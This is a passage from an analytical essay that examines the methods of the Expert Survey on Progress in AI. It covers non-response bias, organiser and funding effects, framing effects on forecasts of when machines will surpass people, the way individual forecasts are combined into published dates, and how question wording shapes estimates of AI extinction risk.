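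In 2016 and 2022, the team invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. AI Impacts describes AAAI and IJCAI as slightly less prestigious than the other conferences but covering a broader range of AI topics. Anyone who published at one of these venues in the previous year qualifies for the same email invitation, whether they are a professor with fifty papers or a student with one.

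| Round | Venues | Invitations | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2022 | 2 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The number of invitations for 2022 is an estimate based on the number of replies and the response rate. The 2023 figure leaves out addresses that did not work. If the 2024 figure includes such addresses, it is fairer to compare it with the 2023 response rate that also includes them, which is 14%. The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher than in any of these rounds.

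The team announces the survey in advance, sends many reminders and pays respondents, most recently $50 for about a quarter of an hour. In 2022, 8 to 9% of people had replied before the team sent several reminders, which roughly doubled the rate. Grace and colleagues also found that payment increased participation. Payment gives people a reason to answer that has nothing to do with their opinions about AI, which should reduce bias. But $50 probably means more to a graduate student than to a well-paid engineer at an AI company, so payment may also affect who answers.

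In 2024, the team removed 472 of the 2,052 respondents (23%) because it had invited them by mistake. If 23% of all invitations were mistakes, about 15,300 went to the intended authors, and their response rate was still 10%. If people invited by mistake were less likely to reply, they made up more than 23% of the list, and the intended authors' response rate was higher than 10%. If the 472 were the only mistakes, the response rate was about 8%.

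Similar mistakes in earlier rounds would affect comparisons between years. The 2023 results cover all 2,778 people who replied, apparently including anyone invited by mistake. If those people also made up 23% of the replies, and only 31% of them put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, then the share among the intended authors would already have been 51% in 2023, the same as in 2024, and there would be no rise in concern. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the apparent rise is only four or five percentage points, and a change in screening could produce a difference of that size.

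### Whom the list leaves out

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented on the list, and may also be less likely to answer when they are on it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey, begun in 2019, of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much researchers publish and how often others cite them. The paper reports no worrying level of response bias overall. Still, some of the researchers building the newest systems could be missing from ESPAI because they published nothing at the six venues, and others because they ignored the email.

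Their absence may make ESPAI's dates for advanced AI too late. According to Portfolio, the heads of the leading laboratories expect much faster progress than the median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project that surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month. But company heads have a commercial reason to promise fast progress, and their staff may not agree with them. It is hard to guess whether the same absence makes ESPAI's estimates of extinction risk too high or too low, because people who fear advanced AI may refuse to work at these companies or may join one to make its systems safer.

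Including the missing laboratory staff would have only a limited effect on the overall share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more. Suppose these staff are a tenth of all AI researchers and 80% of them would give an answer in that range. Including them would raise the overall share from 51% to 54%. If only 20% of them would, the share would fall to 48%. Their absence matters more to a reader who wants to learn from the best-informed people, because laboratory staff see the newest systems before anyone else does.

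The list also leaves out engineers who build AI systems without publishing, and researchers who publish only at specialised conferences on computer vision, robotics or computational linguistics. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That question is too different from ESPAI's to show whether computational linguists are more or less worried than other AI researchers.

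There is better evidence on the effect of adding academic venues to the list. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. Adding a seventh or eighth venue would therefore probably change little. The comparison doesn't show what people who do not publish at all think. The list also omits anyone who entered the field later. The researchers invited in 2024 had published in 2023, and the results appeared in September 2026.

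Inviting junior authors on equal terms seems to do little harm. In 2023, seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

It is less clear whether people who publish conference papers are experts on the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts researchers' direct knowledge of technical progress as a strength of expert surveys, but that knowledge is more useful for judging what machines will soon be able to do than for estimating the chance of extinction. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often forecast poorly, even in their own subject, but still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make educated guesses.

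The alternative is to invite people who work on AI risks, as the MIT group did for its Delphi study. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* required participants to have either two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions in areas such as AI governance. Of the 826 people whose invitations the group could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants seem to have come through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, so there is no response rate for them. Such a panel has thought more about the risks than a typical conference author, but many of its members probably chose their jobs because they were worried. ESPAI's list is clearly better for finding out what AI researchers in general think.

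### What a 10% response rate allows

AI Impacts denies that ESPAI's response rate is low for a survey of its kind. It cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. It also points out that a comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of only 4%. These comparisons are a good answer to the charge that the team recruited carelessly, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be badly biased if the people who stayed away had different opinions, as the commenter "lilly" worried.

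Without any evidence about the non-respondents, the 2024 replies show only that between 4% and 96% of the whole list would put the risk at 10% or more. To get a narrower answer, one has to assume something about how opinion affects participation. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more are *k* times as likely to reply as the others, and let *q* be their true share. Their replies are then proportional to *kq*, and everyone else's to 1 − *q*, so the share that appears in the survey is

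*p* = *kq* / (*kq* + 1 − *q*).

Solving for the true share gives

*q* = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.51 and *k* = 3, the true share is 0.51 / (0.51 + 1.47), or about 26%. The table shows other values of *k* and the response rates each group would need for an overall rate of 10%.

| *k* | Response rate of those who put the risk at 10% or more | Response rate of the others | True share who put it at 10% or more |
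|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 15% | 68% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 8% | 41% |
| 2 | 15% | 7.5% | 34% |
| 3 | 20% | 7% | 26% |
| 10 | 54% | 5% | 9% |

The claim that half of AI researchers see a risk of at least 10% could easily be wrong if worried researchers were more likely to reply. If 12% of the more worried group replied and 8% of the others did, the true share would be 41%, and the organisers would be unlikely to notice the difference in response rates. The claim that a substantial minority see such a risk is much less sensitive to who replied. For the true share to be below a tenth, more than half of the worried researchers on the list would have to have replied, compared with about one in twenty of the rest.

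The same reasoning applies to the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the December 2024 answers were 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter were 25% or more. If people who would answer 1% or less were a third as likely to reply as everyone else, the median of the whole list would be about 1%. If people who would answer 25% or more were instead the ones a third as likely to reply, it would be about 25%.

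Even the change between 2023 and 2024 could come from who replied. The pooled share of respondents answering 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51% while the response rate fell. This could happen without any researcher changing their mind if participation fell by just under a fifth among the more worried researchers and by about a third among the others. A real change of opinion is quite plausible after fourteen months of rapid AI progress and public argument, but it is hard to distinguish in the survey data from a change in who answers.

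### Evidence about the people who did not reply

The size of *k* therefore matters. Nobody can observe it directly, but several facts about the survey make the extreme values unlikely.

The invitation is one influence on who answers. When Müller and Bostrom wrote to AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, they named themselves and said they would use the answers for Bostrom's new book on superintelligence. The 2023 ESPAI invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. It linked to earlier rounds, but the abstract of the 2016 paper is about forecast dates, and the web page on the 2022 round mentions extinction only some way down. Most people therefore didn't know about the extinction question and could not have refused because of it. They could still have refused because the future of AI did not interest them or because they thought predicting it was a waste of time. People with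 that attitude may well think the risk is small, and a vague invitation doesn't make them more likely to answer.

Some people see the questions before deciding whether to take part. They can look at three pages before they have to answer anything, and the third mentions extinction. According to AI Impacts, around 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, which would be about 490 people in 2023. If all of them would have put the risk below 10%, including them would lower the share at 10% or more from about 47% to 40%. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. This worst case is unrealistic, because many of them probably left before the third page, but it shows that the effect need not be trivial.

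People who start the survey but don't finish it are a smaller problem, at least in 2023, when 95% of respondents finished. AI Impacts considered a case in which the least concerned 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, and the median answer would still have been 5%.

Missing answers are a much bigger problem in the 2022 survey, because only 73% of respondents finished it. Of the 738 respondents, 559 answered the question on extremely bad outcomes, and 48% of those who answered gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Depending on how the other 179 would have answered, the figure for all 738 could be anywhere from 36% to 61%. In 2023, the corresponding range was only 37% to 40%. The drop from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023 could therefore be due entirely to people abandoning the earlier survey, rather than to growing optimism.

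The 2024 median of 10% is also less secure than the 2023 median of 5%. Of the 1,580 people in the final sample, 91 did not answer the extinction question. If about 30 more people had answered and put the risk below 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%.

For the 2023 round, the team looked up details of many non-respondents to see whether some groups were underrepresented. Most groups replied at similar rates. The largest difference that AI Impacts mentions is that women replied at about 66% of the overall rate. Women also tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so even if the share of women answering 10% or more were 20 points lower than the share of men, correcting for women's lower response rate would change the overall share by less than one point.

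People with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. They expected human-level AI earlier than others and gave a higher median risk, so a sample with the right share of them would look slightly more worried, which is the opposite of the bias critics suspect. Both comparisons cover only traits the team could look up. A sample can match the profession in sex, region and seniority and still contain too many people who worry about AI, just as the audience at a political rally might match the town in age and sex but not in politics.

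AI Impacts' strongest evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which at most meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Their median estimate of the risk was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey to campaign about it, so an excess of activists cannot have produced the 5%.

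Dedicated AI safety researchers also seem too few to have produced most of the concern. They are probably more likely to take part, and a few wrote to the organisers to make sure colleagues had received invitations. But nearly all of them would presumably have reported a particular interest in the social impacts of such machines, and only 10.3% of respondents did. Even if all of those respondents put the risk at 10% or more, so did about 40% of the others.

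However, neither calculation shows that the people who replied are typical of those who had thought little about the subject. Of two researchers who have never considered the dangers of AI, one might find the emailed invitation intriguing and a little alarming and fill in the survey, while the other might think it sounds like science fiction and delete it. Both belong to the group whose median AI Impacts calculated, but only the first is in the data. Excluding activists limits one reason for *k* to be large, but this milder selection could still make it 1.5 or 2.

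Other answers also suggest that the respondents were not mostly AI safety advocates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". A sample full of advocates would probably have answered differently. Still, respondents may have been thinking of the general public, and a person can consider most public fears confused and still worry about extinction.

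In 2024, the ESPAI team included a link where non-respondents could say why they had refused, and 12 people used it. Two gave reasons tied to their opinions, objecting that they expected such research to increase support for slowing AI progress and to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of existing systemic problems. AI Impacts considers it possible but unlikely that such motives account for about 10% of non-respondents. If they did, and all of these people put the risk below 10% while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share putting it at 10% or more would be 46% instead of 51%. AI Impacts is right that this would be a small effect. But 12 people out of nearly 18,000 are a far more self-selected group than the survey's own respondents, and someone who writes "no time" might have found the time if the subject had worried them.

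The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which covered a similar population, gives some reason for caution. Its response rate was 20%, higher than in any ESPAI round since 2022. Grace and colleagues report that its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This is what one would expect if higher response rates brought in more unconcerned researchers. But one comparison cannot establish that, because the surveys took place in different years and the rest of the questionnaire could also explain the difference. The 2016 ESPAI round also had a somewhat higher response rate than later rounds, and its median was still 5%.

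The combined evidence makes it very unlikely that only a tenth of the researchers on the list would put the risk at 10% or more, but it only weakly supports the claim that half of them would. A true share between a third and three fifths seems reasonable (*k* between about 2 and 0.7), but this is a judgment, and no one has measured the share directly.

### Recognisable organisers and funders

A vague invitation does less to prevent self-selection if people recognise who sent it. AI Impacts has close links with the community working on existential risk from AI. Researchers who share its concerns might answer out of sympathy, while others might refuse because they expect the results to serve a cause.

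In 2022, Katja Grace sent survey invitations with different combinations of affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford University, its Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts. Some invitations had none. Before reminders, response rates were 8 to 9% for every combination of logos. They varied more by affiliation, but in no sensible pattern. Invitations that mentioned Oxford alone did especially well, while those that mentioned Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly.

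Grace was mainly trying to raise the response rate, so she sent small batches of emails one after another and changed other parts of the email as she went. She does not claim that this was a careful experiment. A well-known logo might also attract worried researchers and repel sceptical ones in equal numbers, which would bias the answers without changing the response rate. To detect this, the team would have to assign logos at random to large groups and compare the groups' opinions as well as their response rates.

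AI Impacts offers two further arguments that recognition of the organisers did not skew the results. In 2016 hardly anyone had heard of the organisation, yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same as in 2023. In 2023 the median was at least 5% among researchers educated in the United States, Europe and Asia, and in both industry and academia, although some of these groups must know the organisers better than others. Only four respondents in the 2024 round mentioned Grace by name in their written answers, but most people who recognise an organiser have no reason to write it down.

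Critics also object to the funding. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and both fund work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A team that depends on such funders might be tempted to give them worrying results.

Grace replies that money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone in particular. The team also paid respondents much of the money it raised specifically for the survey. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then introduce it on purpose.

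This makes deliberate distortion unlikely, as does the team's publication of its anonymised data and full list of questions, which lets critics repeat the analysis. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions are identical to those in 2016 and 2022, so the team could not adjust the main questions after seeing which ones produced alarming answers. The papers on the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds also passed peer review at the same journal.

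Funding can affect a survey even when everyone involved is honest. People who take extinction seriously are more likely to think of asking about it, to run a survey that does, and to pay for one. This helps explain why the best-known survey of AI researchers, ESPAI, asks every participant about human extinction, when another team might have used the space for unemployment or surveillance. It doesn't make the answers false. The most convincing reply to concerns about funding would be for sceptics to send ESPAI's questions to a fresh sample from the same population of authors and get similar answers.

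A team could also, whatever its views, survey fewer people and try for a much higher response rate. The $100,000 spent on paying about 2,000 respondents $50 each would cover $500 each for 200 researchers picked at random from the list. Suppose 160 of them replied and 51% again put the risk at 10% or more. The margin of error from random sampling would be about 8 percentage points, much larger than ESPAI's. But whatever the other 40 believed, the share among all 200 would be between 41% and 61%, compared with a possible range of 4% to 96% for everyone ESPAI invited.

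No one knows whether $500 would persuade 80% of AI researchers to answer, and the best-paid laboratory staff might ignore it as easily as they ignore $50. AI Impacts has suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the share of worried researchers stayed near one half as the response rate rose, most of the doubt about non-response would disappear. If the share fell steadily, the headline figures from every earlier round would need correcting.

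## How wording changes the answers on AI timelines and extinction

Even if every invited researcher had replied, ESPAI's results would still depend on how the questions were worded. Survey researchers call it a framing effect when answers change because of wording or format that should not matter. They can detect one with a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns respondents different versions of the same question. ESPAI contains several of these experiments, and some have found no framing effect. In 2023, half of the people asked about AI safety research saw an extra example, about biased AI systems, and Grace and colleagues report that it did not affect the answers. But different wordings of the question about when machines will surpass people produced answers decades apart.

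### Every task and every occupation

ESPAI defines two milestones for machines outdoing people at everything. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both milestones, the survey told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

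In 2023, 1,714 people answered questions about HLMI and 774 answered questions about FAOL. The table gives the year by which each milestone reaches a 50% chance in the combined forecast. The figures for 2016 to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
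| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, mainly because both forecast dates have moved closer. In both 2023 and 2024, full automation of labor (FAOL) was forecast to be about four times as far away as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

If respondents were consistent, they would not expect FAOL to come later than HLMI. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and combining those tasks is itself a task, so once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can take over every occupation. FAOL could even come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation. The chance of FAOL by any given year must therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by that year. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. It gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which suggests something like 15 or 20% by 2047.

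The survey software randomly assigned researchers to different questions, so the gap is between groups and does not mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should give nearly the same date if they understand the two questions to be about the same event.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect but misquotes the definition of HLMI. It uses Müller and Bostrom's definition, the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. That definition would make the gap much less puzzling, because matching typical workers in most professions is far easier than beating all workers in every one.

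### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the difference. In the preprint of the 2023 results, they suggested that some respondents might have taken FAOL to require adoption, despite the instruction. "Full automation of labour" does suggest an economy in which nobody works. However, the same respondents estimated when truck drivers and retail salespeople would become fully automatable, and a chart in the published paper puts both before 2040. Those dates would be very early if respondents had been estimating when the last human driver would retire. They may have started thinking about adoption only at the final question, but nothing in the results suggests this.

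The preprint also mentions physical work. People might picture an occupation as involving hands and tools, and a task as something done on a computer. If this were why respondents dated FAOL so late, they should have named manual jobs when asked, just before the FAOL question, for a job they expected to last longest. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, health care with 56, and then management and the arts. Health care includes surgeons, who need skilled hands, but none of the five categories includes electricians or plumbers.

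Another difference is that the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", while the FAOL group could allow for a war or an economic collapse. The HLMI forecast reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it was at around 30% in 2037, when the FAOL forecast had reached only 10%. For the assumption to explain that whole gap, respondents would have needed to see at least a two-thirds chance of a major disruption to science by 2037. Very few people can have been that pessimistic, so the assumption explains at most a small part of the gap.

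The order of the steps is a more likely explanation. Before respondents reached the FAOL question, they had estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, so they already had a hard case in mind. Respondents to the HLMI question read the words "every task", but no one asked them to think of the hardest task, and they could easily picture a generally brilliant machine instead.

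The answers about individual tasks suggest that this happened. According to the preprint, respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. They gave HLMI, which covers every task, an even chance within 24 years. Both answers could be right, because a machine could be better than all mathematicians without solving a problem that none of them has solved. But a respondent who had such problems in mind would probably have put HLMI later.

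The team could test this by asking half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task first, and by letting half of the FAOL group skip the list of occupations. If the order is responsible, the two dates should move closer together. Until someone runs this test, there is no reason to prefer either date as the measure of what AI researchers expect. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) admits that its headline date "biasedly" left out the answers about FAOL. Many later accounts have repeated the HLMI date without this warning.

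Changes over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, as long as the wording stays the same. Both milestones moved closer in 2023 and again in 2024. Between 2016 and 2022, however, HLMI moved one year closer and FAOL moved 28 years further away, so the answers to these two questions didn't show whether researchers had come to expect faster or slower progress. The 2016 round also had only 352 respondents.

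### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI uses two formats for questions about dates. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. In the fixed-years format, they say how likely the milestone is to be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last period is 40 years because of a mistake in an early questionnaire, which the team has kept so that the rounds remain comparable. Each respondent gets one randomly chosen format for the whole survey.

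In the 2023 round, the 50% date for HLMI was 2040 in the fixed-probabilities format and 2057 in the fixed-years format, although a person with a definite forecast would describe the same curve in either. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. It is probably not an accident, since the fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. However, even 2057 was only 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022, so the change in opinion does not depend on the format.

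Nobody knows which format is more accurate. The answers may differ partly because people reach for familiar numbers. When asked for years, they may think of 10, 20 and 50. When asked for percentages, they may start with a small one for the nearest date and hesitate to go near 100 for the latest.

Some respondents also misread the question. In 2023, about 200 people gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a lower chance within 20 years than within 10, which is impossible. A few of them seem to have divided 100% among the three periods. Someone who did this and expected a 20% chance in the first period, 30% in the second and 50% in the third would have entered those numbers instead of the correct 20, 50 and 100. The team removed answers that added up to 100 only if the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. Any other answers of this kind stayed in the data and make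 the fixed-years dates too late. This may well be a minor cause, because there is no sign that many people made the mistake.

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines without asking for a date. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years, the rest will take *T*(1 − *f*)/*f* years at the same speed. For example, an area that covered 20% of the distance in five years would need another 20 years. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL.

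This agreement supports the HLMI date less than it seems to, because each respondent was thinking of a single area, such as computer vision, and machines would reach human level at everything only when the slowest area did. On the other hand, the calculation ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

### From three points to one date

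The team calculates the published dates from respondents' answers, so it's possible that no respondent gave any of them. It first cleans the answers, for example by changing 2033 to 10 where the form asks for a number of years. It then fits a curve to each respondent's answers and averages the curves.

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fits a gamma distribution to these three points. This is a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. The probability that the milestone has arrived within *t* years is

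*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*,

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually passes close to the three points and not exactly through them. It also supplies probabilities for years about which the researcher said nothing.

The team then averages the curves of all *n* respondents:

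*F̄*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)) / *n*.

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Different correct ways of summarizing the same forecasts can give different dates. In a hypothetical example, three researchers give HLMI an even chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 200 years respectively. Each thinks its chance of arriving is the same every year until it arrives, which gives a gamma curve with *k* = 1. The median of their three dates is 20 years and the mean is about 77 years, while the average of their curves reaches 50% after about 25 years.

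The year 2047 is the date at which the average curve crosses 50%, though *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and many other accounts call it a median estimate. That date can differ noticeably from the median answer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 round, gives a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of FAOL, while the combined forecast in the table above is 120 years. Part of this difference must come from the question format, because the 100-year figure covers people who were asked for years, and the combined forecast also includes those who were asked for probabilities.

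One clear advantage of averaging curves is that it can handle people who answer "never". In 2023 the team entered such answers as 100 million years. If it had averaged the dates, a single "never" among 1,714 answers would have made the average date for HLMI about 58,000 years later. In an average of curves, that person counts as giving a probability of almost zero for every year that matters, whether the team enters a million years or a billion. Such answers still lower the average, so if one person in ten says "never", the other nine must average about 56% before the whole group reaches 50%.

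The method also makes distant dates unstable. In the 2023 forecast, the probability of HLMI rises by 40 percentage points between 2027 and 2047, or two points a year. The probability of FAOL rises by the same amount between 2037 and 2116, or about half a point a year. If all respondents raised their probabilities by five points, the date for HLMI would come forward by two or three years and the date for FAOL by about ten. This helps explain why the date for FAOL has moved from 2136 to 2164 and then back to 2116 and 2098. Even the 48-year drop in one round can come from a fairly modest change in the probabilities.

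Some of the team's other choices matter little. Changes to the code and data cleaning after the 2022 round moved the date for HLMI from 2059 to 2060. Giving the two formats equal weight matters more, because using only one of them in 2023 would have moved the published date seven years earlier or ten years later. Reporting HLMI and FAOL separately had the largest effect. If the team had treated them as the same event and averaged all the curves, the date would have fallen between 2047 and 2116.

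### Four questions about catastrophe

Nearly all respondents answer two questions about the worst outcomes. In the first, they assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later they answer one of three versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment. In the general version, they estimate how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second version gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" instead of AI advances. The third adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

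The results for 2023 come from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts:

| Question | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean answer to the "extremely bad" question was 9%. In 2024, the general version had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Portfolio reports that the mean of all 1,489 answers to the three versions that year was 18.2%, so the other two must also have averaged about 18%.

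These differences are small compared with the effect of wording on dates, but some are in the wrong direction. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet respondents gave it a higher median. Psychologists have long known that people sometimes judge a detailed story more likely than the broader event that includes it, because the detail makes it easier to imagine. The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, since the shares answering 10% or more were only four points apart. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size in roughly one survey in ten. The 2022 round also had medians of 5% for the general version and 10% for loss of control, but only about 150 people answered each.

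The 100-year limit lowered the share answering 10% or more from 47% to 41%, and chance is unlikely to explain the drop. A drop makes sense, because a catastrophe within a century is less likely than one at any time. It may be small because respondents expect the danger to come soon if it comes at all, or because many of them paid little attention to the time limit.

AI Impacts argues that because the other two versions of the extinction question are narrower than the general one, a group whose median for a narrower risk is at least 5% must also have a median of at least 5% for the general risk. This holds if respondents are consistent, and the median for the general version was at least 5% anyway. But relying on such reasoning for a question the team had not asked directly would be risky, because respondents dated full automation of labor (FAOL) 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence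 (HLMI).

The "extremely bad" question produced lower answers than the others, although it assumes that HLMI will be built and covers any extremely bad outcome, with extinction only as an example. Both features should have raised the answers. The most likely reason for the lower answers is the format. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes see the good and neutral ones and have to leave room for them, whereas people asked only about a catastrophe have to think of the alternatives themselves. The comparison is especially informative because nearly the same people answered both questions. In the combined answers to the three later versions, about 47% gave 10% or more, so at least one respondent in twelve must have given less than 10% on the "extremely bad" question and 10% or more on the next.

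The answers to the five-part question also show that medians don't always form a coherent forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the 2016 medians, from extremely good to extremely bad, as 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%.

### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts added "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived, so the answers don't show how likely respondents think literal extinction is. A researcher who answers 10% might mean 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse.

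The phrase also doesn't settle what counts as disempowerment. Most people would include a future in which machines keep a few humans in captivity. It is less clear whether respondents should include one in which people live long and comfortable lives but AI systems make every important decision, or one in which a small group uses AI to rule everyone else forever. Because of the word "similarly", respondents also have to compare such a future with extinction, and people who agree about what AI is likely to do may well disagree about that comparison.

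Grace and colleagues thought the similar answers to all four questions might mean that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. That is possible, but similar percentages are weak evidence that people had the same events in mind, since people often answer 5% or 10% to all kinds of questions about unlikely dangers. AI Impacts has since written that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total. Some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their written answers, and AI researchers seem to express concern about other things more often than about extinction.

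AI Impacts calls it misleading to shorten the result to "risk of extinction" if many respondents were thinking of something else. The distinction also matters for prevention, because measures against an engineered virus would do little to stop governments and companies from handing over their decisions to machines one by one. Asking for two separate probabilities would solve most of the problem, although the first answers would not be comparable with those from earlier rounds.

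### Lightning and the 1-in-X format

In *Forecasting existential risks*, a report on a forecasting tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) describe a much larger effect of wording. They asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI, but worded the question in different ways. Some graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues note that this group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, which would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

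The experiment changed two things at once, and either could have lowered the answers. The examples gave people very small numbers to compare with. The "1 in X" format also made such numbers easy to write, whereas a percentage box encourages whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1. If the effect also occurs among AI researchers, their median of 5% might reflect the answer box more than their beliefs.

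AI Impacts doubts that answers of 5% were attempts to express tiny probabilities, because a respondent who thought the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if all of these were clumsy attempts to express tiny probabilities. It would also be strange if many respondents believed the risk was above 10% but hardly any believed it was near 5%.

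This is convincing about rounding, but less so about people who had no number in mind when they reached the question. They may feel only that a catastrophe is unlikely but not absurd, and then look for a number to express that. On a scale from 0 to 100 they might choose 5, and after reading about lightning they might choose 1 in 100,000. Neither answer would be a distorted version of a more exact belief, because they didn't have one.

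AI Impacts also argues that people who think about AI for a long time must come across other rare events to compare it with. If such comparisons lowered estimates, these people should give lower numbers, but respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher ones. This result could still hide a lowering effect, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it.

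AI Impacts knows of only one study that has found the effect, and rightly points out that the lower answers may not be more accurate. The chance of being struck by lightning comes from counting deaths, and no such count exists for AI catastrophes, so the lightning example could push people's estimates too low, just as a percentage box could push them up. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' training with numbers may partly protect them, but do not rule the effect out. They could test for it by giving a few hundred randomly chosen ESPAI respondents the examples and the "1 in X" format. Separating the effects of the two changes would take four groups, one given the examples, one the new format, one both and one neither.

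### The University College London survey

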